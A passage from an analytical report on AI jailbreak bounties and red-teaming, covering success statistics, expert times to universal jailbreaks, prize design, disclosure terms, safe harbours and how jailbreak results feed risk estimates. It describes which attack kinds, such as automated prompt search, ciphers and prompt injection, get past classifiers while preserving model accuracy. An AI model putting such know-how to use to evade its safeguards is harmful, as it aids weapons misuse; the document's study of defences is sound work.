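| 20 | 33% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 63% | 55% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |

In the eight-step case, 1,000 hours of work would produce about 11 successes if 20 people worked 50 hours each, but almost certainly none if 100 people worked ten hours each. Real attackers differ in ability, and an attack that passes one of the demo's levels often helps with the next, so the true pattern lies somewhere between the two columns.

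Participants in the first bounty averaged 26 hours, and the 339 counted participants in the demo averaged 11. Many of the total hours came from people who worked far fewer hours than the fastest success in the demo took. Bounty organisers could easily show how much of the effort was sustained by publishing how many participants worked more than, say, 30 or 50 hours.

The best evidence for a constant success rate per attempt comes from Gray Swan's 2026 contest on prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each of 13 models and found roughly straight lines, meaning that participants were about as successful per attempt near the end as near the beginning. The order of the models also hardly changed. The success rate did not clearly depend on how many people had attacked a model, but most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which is too narrow a range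 to show much.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign and Qwen3 VL, successes began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. The researchers also link sharp bends in the lines for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios.

In a contest that counts every success, the total can rise steadily even if participants discover new attacks irregularly, because they reuse old attacks while they look for new ones. A bounty for universal jailbreaks counts only the discoveries. A linear rise in contest successes is therefore weak evidence that bounty participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate.

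People learn faster when they share their findings, but participants in Anthropic's standing programme are not allowed to share their jailbreaks. Two participants may therefore each spend 20 hours on the same unsuccessful approach. A group of criminals who pooled their notes could make more progress in the same total number of hours. However, Anthropic learns from participants' failed attempts.

Prizes change the rate in a less obvious way, by affecting who takes part. A count of hours already reflects any extra time people work for the money, but it doesn't reflect their skill. After Anthropic offered money for its demo, the average hour may well have come from a more skilled person than before. Because only the first universal jailbreak would earn the $20,000, professionals had much less reason to continue once someone had won it.

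### Uneven skill

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of these families each came entirely from one participant.

When skill is this uneven, a test that finds nothing is less reassuring than the constant-rate model implies. For example, a bounty might have 20 participants who work 50 hours each. Each has a one in 20 chance of being an expert who finds a universal jailbreak every 25 hours on average, and the others never find any. The average rate is one finding per 500 hours, so the constant-rate model predicts two findings and a 14 per cent chance of none. The true chance of none is 41 per cent, mainly because there is often no expert among the 20. The bounds in the first table are too tight for the same reason.

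Recruiting more participants raises the chance of including someone who can find a universal jailbreak, while getting more hours from the same people does not. If one person in 500 can find one, a random group of 183 has a 69 per cent chance of including nobody who can. A random group of 13,960, the number who tried the demo, would include about 28 people who can. Companies that invite people with a record of jailbreaking should need far fewer participants, but how many fewer depends on how well they choose.

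### The crowd's hours and the finder's hours

Participants in the probe campaign worked a total of 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it estimated that it took them 30 hours. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it reflects the effort of a search by a group like this one, rather than the effort of one person who turned out to be able to do it.

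The hours a successful participant spent may not be a good estimate of the time a skilled attacker would need. If findings came at a low constant rate, those hours would mostly reflect how long people are willing to work. For example, if every participant gave up after 60 hours, the successful ones would take about 30 hours on average, whether the group as a whole found one jailbreak in 2,000 hours or one in 20,000.

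Anthropic's figures show that the average time to find a vulnerability can be a misleading measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that each of the cascade's five vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average. The exchange classifier had two, one found in 100 hours and the other in less than 30, so its average must have been between 50 and 65 hours. The probe system, at 30 hours, ranks last of the three newer defences by average time but first by discovery rate, though neither ranking is reliable with so few findings.

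If skill is uneven, the hours spent by the person who found the jailbreak become more informative, because the hours of people who could never succeed are no guide to an expert's prospects. Knowing how long the best attackers worked without success would help. Companies could publish that, but so far they have mostly published winners' hours and the combined hours of all participants.

### Expert teams

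In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says its experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, with answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

| Target | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier of two unnamed systems | 10 minutes |
| Biological misuse, system released six months later | More than 7 hours |
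| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6 hours |
| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.6 (2026) | Often within hours |

A red teamer only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but needed a new attack for the second. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

Each of these times is a single observation, but the gap between the first two is large enough to be some evidence that the systems differed in difficulty. If two systems were equally hard and findings came at a constant rate, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about 1 in 43 tests. The institute presumably chose this pair to illustrate progress, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

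The time needed also depends heavily on the subject. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A company's best result in biology is therefore a poor guide to how well its product resists jailbreaks on other subjects. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the six-hour attack worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

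These times are far shorter than those in the bounties. At a rate of one universal jailbreak every seven hours, the probe campaign would have produced about 250, but it produced none. Different defences may explain part of the difference, but the institute does not name the systems behind its biology figures. Its testers have also sometimes had information that bounty participants lack, such as classifier scores. The times are measured from when testers begin work on a particular model, so they don't account for what testers learned from earlier ones.

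The cascade allows a more direct comparison, because both groups attacked the same defence. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Under the constant-rate model, a rate above one per 190,000 attempts is therefore implausible. The experts outside the bounty did find some universal jailbreaks with automated tools, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours or attempts this took. The bound may well have been right for bounty participants, but it can't be used to predict how a different group with better tools would do.

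A crowd is still worth paying for, because it may include someone with an idea that a small team would never have, and because its results show a company roughly how many people can break its defence. A week with a strong expert team is probably more useful than another 1,000 hours from a general bounty for estimating how long the defence would hold against a determined professional.

### Automated attackers

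Automation makes hours and attempts even harder to interpret, because a person may spend an hour setting up a search that then makes thousands of attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team responded when an unnamed system refused a dangerous question. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts until the system answered. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

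OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that computer time shouldn't be treated as equivalent to human time. The company's automated search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, yet it evidently missed attacks on the model's cyber safeguards that the UK institute's experts could find within hours. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts could see more of how the safeguards worked and the two groups may have set different standards for success.

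OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. Outsiders can't judge whether it has succeeded because no bounty organizer has reported what a successful search costs, including computing and the salaries of the people who direct it.

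## What the prizes and terms reward

How an organiser pays affects what attackers look for, when they report it and when they stop, but there is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose incentives ranged from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. They then had a language model make 22,500 attacks under different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. The experiment did not test incentives, because the attacker was a model that doesn't work for money. A comparison of payment schemes therefore has to rest mainly on what each kind of work would earn under them.

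### Four payment schemes

Suppose a bounty has eight target questions and a top reward of $20,000. A winner-takes-all prize goes only to the first person who gets the model to answer all eight with one jailbreak. A sliding scale pays every participant with a new attack $2,500 for each question the model answers. Payment per break gives $300 for each successful answer, whether or not the method is new. A detail bonus adds 5 per cent of the top reward to the sliding-scale payment for each answer well above the pass mark.

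| Work | Winner takes all | Sliding scale | Per break | Sliding scale with detail bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak, after a rival has won | $0 | $20,000 | $2,400 | $20,000 |
| An attack that answers six questions | $0 | $15,000 | $1,800 | $15,000 |
| Extra detail in eight answers that already pass | $0 | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |
| An old attack that also works on a second model | $0 | $0 | $2,400 | $0 |

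A **winner-takes-all** prize is a cheap way to find out whether a universal jailbreak exists. But rivals have no financial reason to continue once somebody has won, so the company learns of one jailbreak and little about how many others exist. Attackers also have a reason to start with variations on familiar methods, because a slow, original approach may come second. Anthropic's public demo had this weakness, and the extra prizes Anthropic paid afterwards could not have influenced anyone who didn't expect them.

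With a sliding scale, a second or third universal jailbreak still earns money, and so does an attack that works on only six questions. But if the last two questions are the hardest, a participant may reasonably take $15,000 and stop. The steeper scale in Anthropic's later campaigns makes stopping early less attractive. A company should prefer the steep scale if it is worried mainly about novices, and the flat one if it is worried about trained chemists.

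**Payment per break** rewards volume. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, participants split a $45,000 pool in proportion to their successes. There were about 62,000 successes, so each paid roughly 73 cents. A success against a weak model earned as much from the pool as one against a strong model, and reusing a template was the quickest way to earn more. This scheme is useful for comparing models, but it draws too little effort to the hardest targets. Gray Swan partly corrected for that by offering $300 prizes for first breaks, about 400 times the payment for an ordinary success.

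Software bounties can run into trouble when reports take little effort to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub ended up with separate public and private schemes. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports the same trouble at Google. A jailbreak bounty is less exposed because the company can check its own logs and run an automatic grader before anyone reads the report.

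An organiser can also reward better evidence. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner of the 2024 event says the organisers added a harder tier on the second day. To reach it, a participant had to find a substantial flaw and collect hundreds of samples showing that the model was prone to it. This requirement discourages people from submitting one lucky answer, but it also leaves them less time to look for other flaws.

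A detail bonus, which the first Anthropic bounty lacked, gives participants a reason to improve an answer that already passes. It helps the company learn how much information an attack can extract. But participants may spend hours refining a known jailbreak instead of looking for another. Any faults in the grading also affect the bonus.

All four schemes pay only for success on the organiser's own list of questions. An attacker who works carefully for 60 hours and fails earns nothing, although such failures are some of the best evidence that a defence is strong. A company could instead pay experienced attackers a fixed rate for sustained attempts, plus a prize for success, so that it knew how much serious effort had gone into the test. Fixed pay alone would be worse, since a contractor could put in the hours without trying hard.

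### Average pay and expected return

Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in its public demo, or about $15 an hour, compared with about $20 in the first bounty. Both figures are rough. The 90 per cent interval for the first bounty's hours gives average pay of about $13 to $29 an hour. Counting the hours of everyone who tried the demo lowers its average to $5.50 or less, though some of those hours came before the company offered any money.

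Almost nobody earned close to these averages. The demo's four successful entrants worked about 50 hours each and earned an average of $275 an hour. The other 335 people who passed at least one level worked about 3,500 hours in total and earned nothing.

Before starting, an entrant doesn't know which group they will be in. Their expected return is:

expected pay per hour = chance of winning × prize ÷ hours of work

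For a $25,000 prize, this gives:

| Chance of winning | 20 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12.50 | $5 | $2.50 |
| 5% | $62.50 | $25 | $12.50 |
| 20% | $250 | $100 | $50 |

An entrant who spends 50 hours and has a 5 per cent chance of winning would earn an average of $25 an hour, but has a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would need a 20 per cent chance of winning to break even, without allowing for the risk.

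Rivals make a winner-takes-all prize much less attractive. Suppose 100 people each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 50 hours. If the company pays every finder $25,000, each entrant's expected pay is $25 an hour. If it pays only the first, someone will almost certainly win, but each entrant's chance of winning is only about 1 per cent, so expected pay falls to about $5 an hour. Hourly pay would be a little higher if the company announced the win and the others stopped early. The company would pay about $25,000 instead of an average of $125,000, but it would hear about one jailbreak instead of an average of five.

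Prizes also have to cover the cost of the search. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

If an attempt costs $14,000 whether or not it succeeds, an entrant needs a 56 per cent chance of winning to break even on a $25,000 prize, and a 28 per cent chance on a $50,000 prize. OpenAI's decision to double its biology prize therefore looks sensible. The true cost may well be higher, because FAR.AI had still found nothing when it reached that figure. But a hobbyist who enjoys the work won't count all their time as an expense.

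Contest earnings are usually modest. Gray Swan's 2025 contest and the concealment contest it reported in 2026 both paid out about $86 per participant. Forbes describes a contestant, Bettridge, who made $10,000 by entering more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's Arena in almost a year, or about $10 per challenge. Forbes remarks that this isn't much for a highly paid software engineer. Under the rules for Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* challenge, earnings below a threshold roll over to future contests, so people who win small amounts may have to wait for their money.

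### Why people take part

At these rates, money can't fully explain why people take part. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most did it in their own time, mainly out of curiosity, for fun, or because they worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems. Some worked on professional red teams or in related research. Many also valued the social credit they got for sharing a good attack, and one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

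The researchers recruited people who were prominent in public discussions, so they probably heard more from those who like to share than from those who work quietly for money. The interviews, which also took place well before the large bounties, are good evidence that many skilled people will attack models without a prize, but poor evidence about what keeps a professional working on a hard target.

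Most participants outside professional teams estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. That was probably enough for the models of 2022, but the fastest completion of Anthropic's demo took 33 hours. Prizes may therefore matter more for keeping people working after they stop enjoying it than for attracting them.

Contests can also lead to a career. Competitions first drew some of the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) into the field. Kahn reports that Gray Swan invites top performers to do paid testing, and Croft writes in *Agent Red-Teaming* that one of the five people who tied for first place in the 2025 contest became a red-team engineer at the company. A public leaderboard helps because employers can look up the results. Participants in Anthropic's standing programme are allowed to say that they belong to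 it, but they can't show anyone what they found, so the cash from a closed bounty has to make up for some of the recognition they miss.

### What else a finder can do

Someone with a working universal jailbreak has at least four alternatives to reporting it.

People who find a jailbreak can publish it, which brings immediate recognition but also gives the attack to people who could not have found it themselves. Within hours of GPT-4o's release in 2024, Pliny the Liberator posted a prompt that broke the model's restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it.

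Participants have some incentive to keep a jailbreaking technique to themselves, because an unreported technique may work on the next model or in the next contest. Anthropic trains on the traffic from its standing programme, so a participant who tries a technique there may help the company block it, even if the attempt earns nothing. A participant who has a strong method but doubts the grading therefore has reason to hold it back.

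People who find a jailbreak can sell it. 0DIN buys jailbreaks openly, but there is little public evidence about prices on illicit markets. In a 2024 VentureBeat interview, Pliny reported earning money from contract work, including red teaming, and knowing of no offers to buy jailbreaks. The Decoder (2025) expected universal jailbreaks to become more valuable as models improved. Buyers can't easily judge a prompt without seeing it, and the developer may block it the next day. Both problems should keep prices down, but a $35,000 bounty still might not outbid a determined criminal or government.

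Jailbreakers can also work on something that pays better. OpenAI's highest base reward for an exceptional software flaw is twice its top prize in biology. Pogorelec reports that its software bounty also has a five-tier loyalty scheme and separate bonus pools for testing new features. A lawyer who is good at persuading chatbots can't easily switch to finding flaws in web applications, but attackers with both skills can, and they are presumably the people a company most wants testing its agents.

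### Vetting, discretion and secrecy

Organisers have good reasons for restricting who takes part. In a biology bounty, the target questions are sensitive, and a successful entry contains the kind of answer the company is trying to keep from people. Organisers also have limited staff time. Anthropic says in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it made the bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback.

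Some restrictions have less to do with these aims. OpenAI requires applicants to have an existing ChatGPT account, which may exclude people it has banned for earlier attacks. Gray Swan excludes under-18s and anyone taking part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. The list of countries presumably reflects sanctions and payment rules, but it means some of the attackers companies worry about most are among the least represented.

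The organiser's control over payment is harder to defend in its present form. Anthropic alone decides which entries earn money, and OpenAI alone decides which partial successes do. Organisers need some discretion because people find ways to satisfy a rubric without getting anything useful, and no written rule can anticipate them all. But a company that rejects an entry saves the reward and can keep saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, so participants have to trust that neither benefit affects its decision.

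Companies could fix this without publishing anything dangerous by letting an outside expert, bound by the same secrecy, hear appeals. Gray Swan did something similar in its 2025 contest, where staff at the UK AI Security Institute handled final appeals. But Gray Swan's general terms make the judges' decisions final.

The secrecy and data agreements are also one-sided. Anthropic may publish what participants submit, but participants may not, even after a fix. This conflicts with the way many jailbreakers work. Inie and colleagues found that people constantly borrowed and adapted one another's prompts, and that even professional teams drew on attacks posted on Twitter. BT6, a group of 28 hackers that includes Pliny, turns down work if it can't release the data, according to Latent Space. A bounty that forbids publication loses such people however much it pays. It's hard to know how much this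 matters, since nobody has counted the skilled attackers who refuse to apply.

Software security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it, often 90 days, and may then publish. Anthropic originally expected to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days, so the need for repair time can't justify keeping them secret permanently.

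The stronger argument for keeping a jailbreak secret indefinitely is that it may still be usable after the developer fixes it. A slightly changed version may get past the fix, and attacks on the most robust models often work on weaker ones. A software patch eventually protects everyone who installs it, but Anthropic's new classifier doesn't protect users of another company's model.

However, that is also an argument for telling the other companies. Read literally, Anthropic's terms mean that someone who discovers that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model cannot warn the rival, or claim a second reward there, without permission. A better agreement would let finders report to any affected developer at once and publish a limited account after a fixed period. The account could give the general class of attack, how many questions it got the model to answer and how long the repair took, but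 not the prompt or the answers. Gray Swan's terms already use a time limit, forbidding participants to share jailbreaks only until it has awarded the prizes. Gray Swan can do this more easily because a trick that makes a simulated assistant delete a calendar is far less dangerous than instructions for growing a pathogen.

### Permission to attack

A bounty also gives participants permission, which other researchers lack, to attack a model without risking their accounts. The permission covers only the attacks the programme asks for. Someone who wants to study a different harm, or whose application is rejected, has to use an ordinary account and risk losing it.

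*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to independent researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from moderation and suspension. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* points out that the technical safe harbour is necessary because a promise not to sue doesn't prevent an automatic ban. Researchers would still have to justify their conduct afterwards, and research that was already illegal would get no protection.

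More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* contrasts their position with that of researchers who study ordinary software, who have company safe harbours, established disclosure norms and protection under US Justice Department policy. The department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy less clearly covers research into whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous answers.

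The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates another uncertainty because it restricts bypassing technical protections. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the US Copyright Office recognised the gap in protection for AI research but did not create an exemption. Boucher, a researcher whose account a platform had suspended, feared that bypassing the suspension would break this law and became extremely reluctant to do similar work. This is one person's account, written to persuade the Copyright Office, and it doesn't show how common such fears are.

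In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt to authorise testing and offer legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to extend earlier protections to work on AI safety and unintended behaviour. This should help, but only if companies adopt it. It also leaves room for judgement about who is acting in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page excludes research for extortion and advises people to ask before doing anything borderline.

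The technical safe harbour is the harder promise for a company to make. An attacker seeking weapons information can claim to be a researcher and may send the same prompts as a real one. If the claim alone protected an account, bans would be useless. Someone therefore has to vet researchers, but it doesn't have to be the company under test. A university or government institute could vouch for them, and the company would then give them accounts that it monitors but doesn't ban for approved work. This would also help address Stanford HAI's objection that neither governments nor independent researchers can check the results of companies' internal testing.

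## What a contest result says about real-world risk

A participant who passes a bounty has got a guarded model to answer a short list of questions. To cause a disaster, a real attacker would still have to work out what to ask, get answers for an entire long task before the developer notices, tell right answers from wrong ones, and then do the practical work in a laboratory or on a network. The answers would also have to give the attacker something new, which Anthropic's severity scale measures as capability gain.

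### Contest conditions and real ones

Contests mainly test whether people can get the answers, and even there the conditions differ from those of a real attack.

| | In most bounties and demos | In a real attack | The contest makes an attack look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A grader says which answers pass | The attacker has to try the answers out | Easier than it is |
| Defence | Often fixed while the test runs | The developer can repair it at any time | Easier |
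| Accounts | No bans | Suspension, a ban or a report to the police | Easier |
| Questions | A known list of five to ten | The attacker has to work out what to ask | Easier |
| Attackers | People the organiser admits, or who care to enter | Anyone, including criminals and states | Harder than it is |
| Time | Often days or weeks | As long as the attacker likes | Harder |
| Money | Prizes of up to $50,000 | Whatever the attacker's backers will spend | Harder |
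| Sharing | Usually forbidden | Attackers can trade and combine techniques | Harder |
| Routes | One guarded system, usually one subject | Any model, several accounts, books and experts | Harder |

The grader is probably participants' biggest advantage over real attackers. Anthropic pointed out after its public demo that a bad actor could check an answer only by following the instructions in it. A novice might spend weeks and a lot of money before discovering that something had gone wrong, and might still not know which step had failed.

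A list of questions helps participants too, but it limits what the test covers. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose target questions that were safe to reveal. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the bounty did not directly test the most sensitive questions, which the classifiers might guard better or worse than the ones chosen.

The attackers missing from contests matter at least as much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A bounty participant has to get the listed question answered, however suspicious it sounds, while a sophisticated actor can choose a different question that serves the same purpose and that a vaccine researcher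 might also ask.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine steps across sessions, accounts and products, where the safeguards would permit each step on its own. A contest that pays for answers to forbidden questions doesn't test for this kind of misuse.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving testers more help than an attacker would have, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than a red team. By that reasoning, a contest's generous conditions make up for its short length. But how well they do so depends on the attacker. A grader gives testers a large advantage over an attacker who can't judge the model's answers, but little advantage over a weapons scientist who can.

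Contest results probably overstate what a novice could do alone, because the conditions that make contests easier than real attacks would help novices most. The exception is a novice who gets a working jailbreak from somebody more skilled. A well-funded group, such as a state programme, would have more time, money and expertise than contestants do, so the results probably understate what it could do.

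### The many-step model and its flaw

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate real-world uplift from the results of the first bounty. They imagined a process with multiple steps that must all succeed. At each step, an attacker using the guarded model has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40 per cent chance of getting a partial one. The attacker completes the step 95 per cent of the time with a detailed answer and 50 per cent of the time with a partial one.

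The 0.6 per cent in the earlier ten-step example was the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row. The attacker's chance of completing the process is higher than that, because a partial answer is sometimes enough. The chance of completing one step is:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.77 to the tenth power, or 7.3 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for someone with an unguarded model, so the safeguards cut the risk about eightfold. The reduction grows quickly as the process gets longer, and for 50 steps the researchers report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

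They acknowledge that real steps are not independent and that a novice could often recover from a mistake by asking again. A bigger problem with multiplying the probabilities is that a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question. Someone who has one gets a detailed answer at the fiftieth step as well as the first, so the calculation gives the wrong result in exactly the case the bounty was meant to find. In its severity framework, Anthropic makes the related point that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps an attacker needs.

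The next table keeps the researchers' figures for completing a step but changes who has a universal jailbreak:

| Situation | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 60% | 7.7% |
| Guarded model, independent answers | 7.3% | 0.0002% |
| The same, but 1 attacker in 100 has a universal jailbreak | 7.9% | 0.08% |
| 60 attackers in 100 have a universal jailbreak, and the others get only partial answers | 36% | 4.6% |

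In the bottom row, the average chance of a detailed answer is still 60 per cent. But for 50 steps, the safeguards cut the risk by less than half, whereas they cut the average risk by a factor of about 36,000 when the answers are independent.

The case of one attacker in 100 is more realistic. For a 50-step process, that one attacker accounts for practically all the risk, so the safeguards can't reduce the total more than a hundredfold, however well they hold up against the other 99. The total risk then depends mainly on how many attackers can get a universal jailbreak, and the 60 per cent figure hardly matters. This is a good reason to make universal jailbreaks the main target of a bounty. If nobody finds one during a bounty, that justifies much less confidence than a 100,000-fold reduction suggests, because the statistical bounds on how often people find them are loose and one finder can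 supply many attackers.

Sharma and colleagues also assume that all steps are equally hard, which makes their model too pessimistic. The target questions in their bounty varied widely in difficulty. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of a detailed answer at five steps and a 30 per cent chance at the other five, the average is still 60 per cent, but the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if the steps were equally hard. An attacker without a universal jailbreak may therefore do worse than the model predicts, unless a book or an expert can supply the hard steps.

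OpenAI reasons similarly in its system card for GPT-5.6, where it worries less about a single biology answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. This is reasonable if an attacker needs a new trick for each step, but extra steps add little protection if the same trick works on all of them.

### How much jailbreaks weaken the model

An attacker who gets a model to answer every question may still find that many of the answers are wrong. Contest results may not show this, because rubric grading scores answers on detail, not correctness.

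In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, without having to judge weapons instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4's science score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 under one attack and 49 under another. The fall is worse than it looks because each question has four answer options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25 per cent. After allowing for guessing, the model lost about 85 per cent of its ability on the test under the first attack and about half under the second.

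But attackers can choose which jailbreak to use, and newer evidence supports the researchers' suspicion that some cost much less.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Many of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty participants and from government red teamers. They tried ten ways of phrasing each request and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7 per cent. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding.

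These averages include many jailbreaks that Anthropic's current classifiers block. The ones that still get through are more relevant. The researchers tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts on three guarded models:

| Kind of jailbreak | Prompts that got past the classifier | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 92–100% | Less than 5% |
| Best prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
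| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied |

The most effective attack was therefore also one of the least damaging to the answers. Refining the automated attack to fool the classifier more thoroughly did not make the answers worse. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 prompts, but the overall pattern is clear.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more in practice than on these tests. Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions, and the jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 per cent on average. However, the security company Penligent, summarising the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that the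 UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks supported long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of offensive security. The institute had built those jailbreaks for hacking, which probably explains much of the difference.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe. They work at Anthropic, which would have benefited from the opposite conclusion, so their recommendation is somewhat more credible.

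### Release decisions

Developers increasingly justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, in which case jailbreaks don't matter, or that the model is capable of it but its safeguards have withstood red teaming. Bounty results are useful only for the second argument. The paper also acknowledges that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of a jailbreak to overall risk.

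Anthropic relied on an argument of the second kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It used that month's bounty on its unreleased classifiers to stress-test the safeguards. The bounty closed four days before the launch, which left little time for repairs, but a serious finding could still have delayed it.

A universal jailbreak does not always stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 although the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones reported to it, and the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient after describing them in an internal report and receiving a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. A month earlier, the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 over a much narrower jailbreak, so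 there was evidently no agreed rule for how a jailbreak should affect a release.

Official evaluators now do some of this work outside the launch schedule. The UK institute began testing OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the testing as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to its models and safeguards so that they could test both before release.

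Continued testing is important because safeguards change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. Any test of the original filter provides little evidence about its replacement. Anthropic says it consulted experts and checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it does not mention a new bounty.

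### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The most detailed attempt to connect red teaming with risk is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK institute. They record how many harmful requests each red teamer has got the model to answer after each hour of work, rather than whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. They use this to estimate how much extra time an attacker would need because of the safeguards.

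They assume that an attacker makes the same requests as someone with an unguarded model but takes longer over them:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the model has answered, Q is the number of requests an attacker would make each day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The function p gives the attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time.

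For example, suppose that a novice using a model without safeguards makes three requests a day and has a 10 per cent chance of success after 60 days, or 180 requests. If red teaming suggests that getting those requests past the safeguards would take another 90 days, the novice needs 150 days to reach the same chance of success. If 30 per cent of would-be attackers would keep going for 60 days but only 5 per cent for 150, the safeguards cut the number who get that far to one-sixth. The developer repeats this calculation for every project length and multiplies by the expected number of attackers and the damage each success would do.

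If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 90 days in the example shrink to almost nothing for every attacker at once, which removes nearly all the protection. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. They conclude that a developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month would be quick enough.

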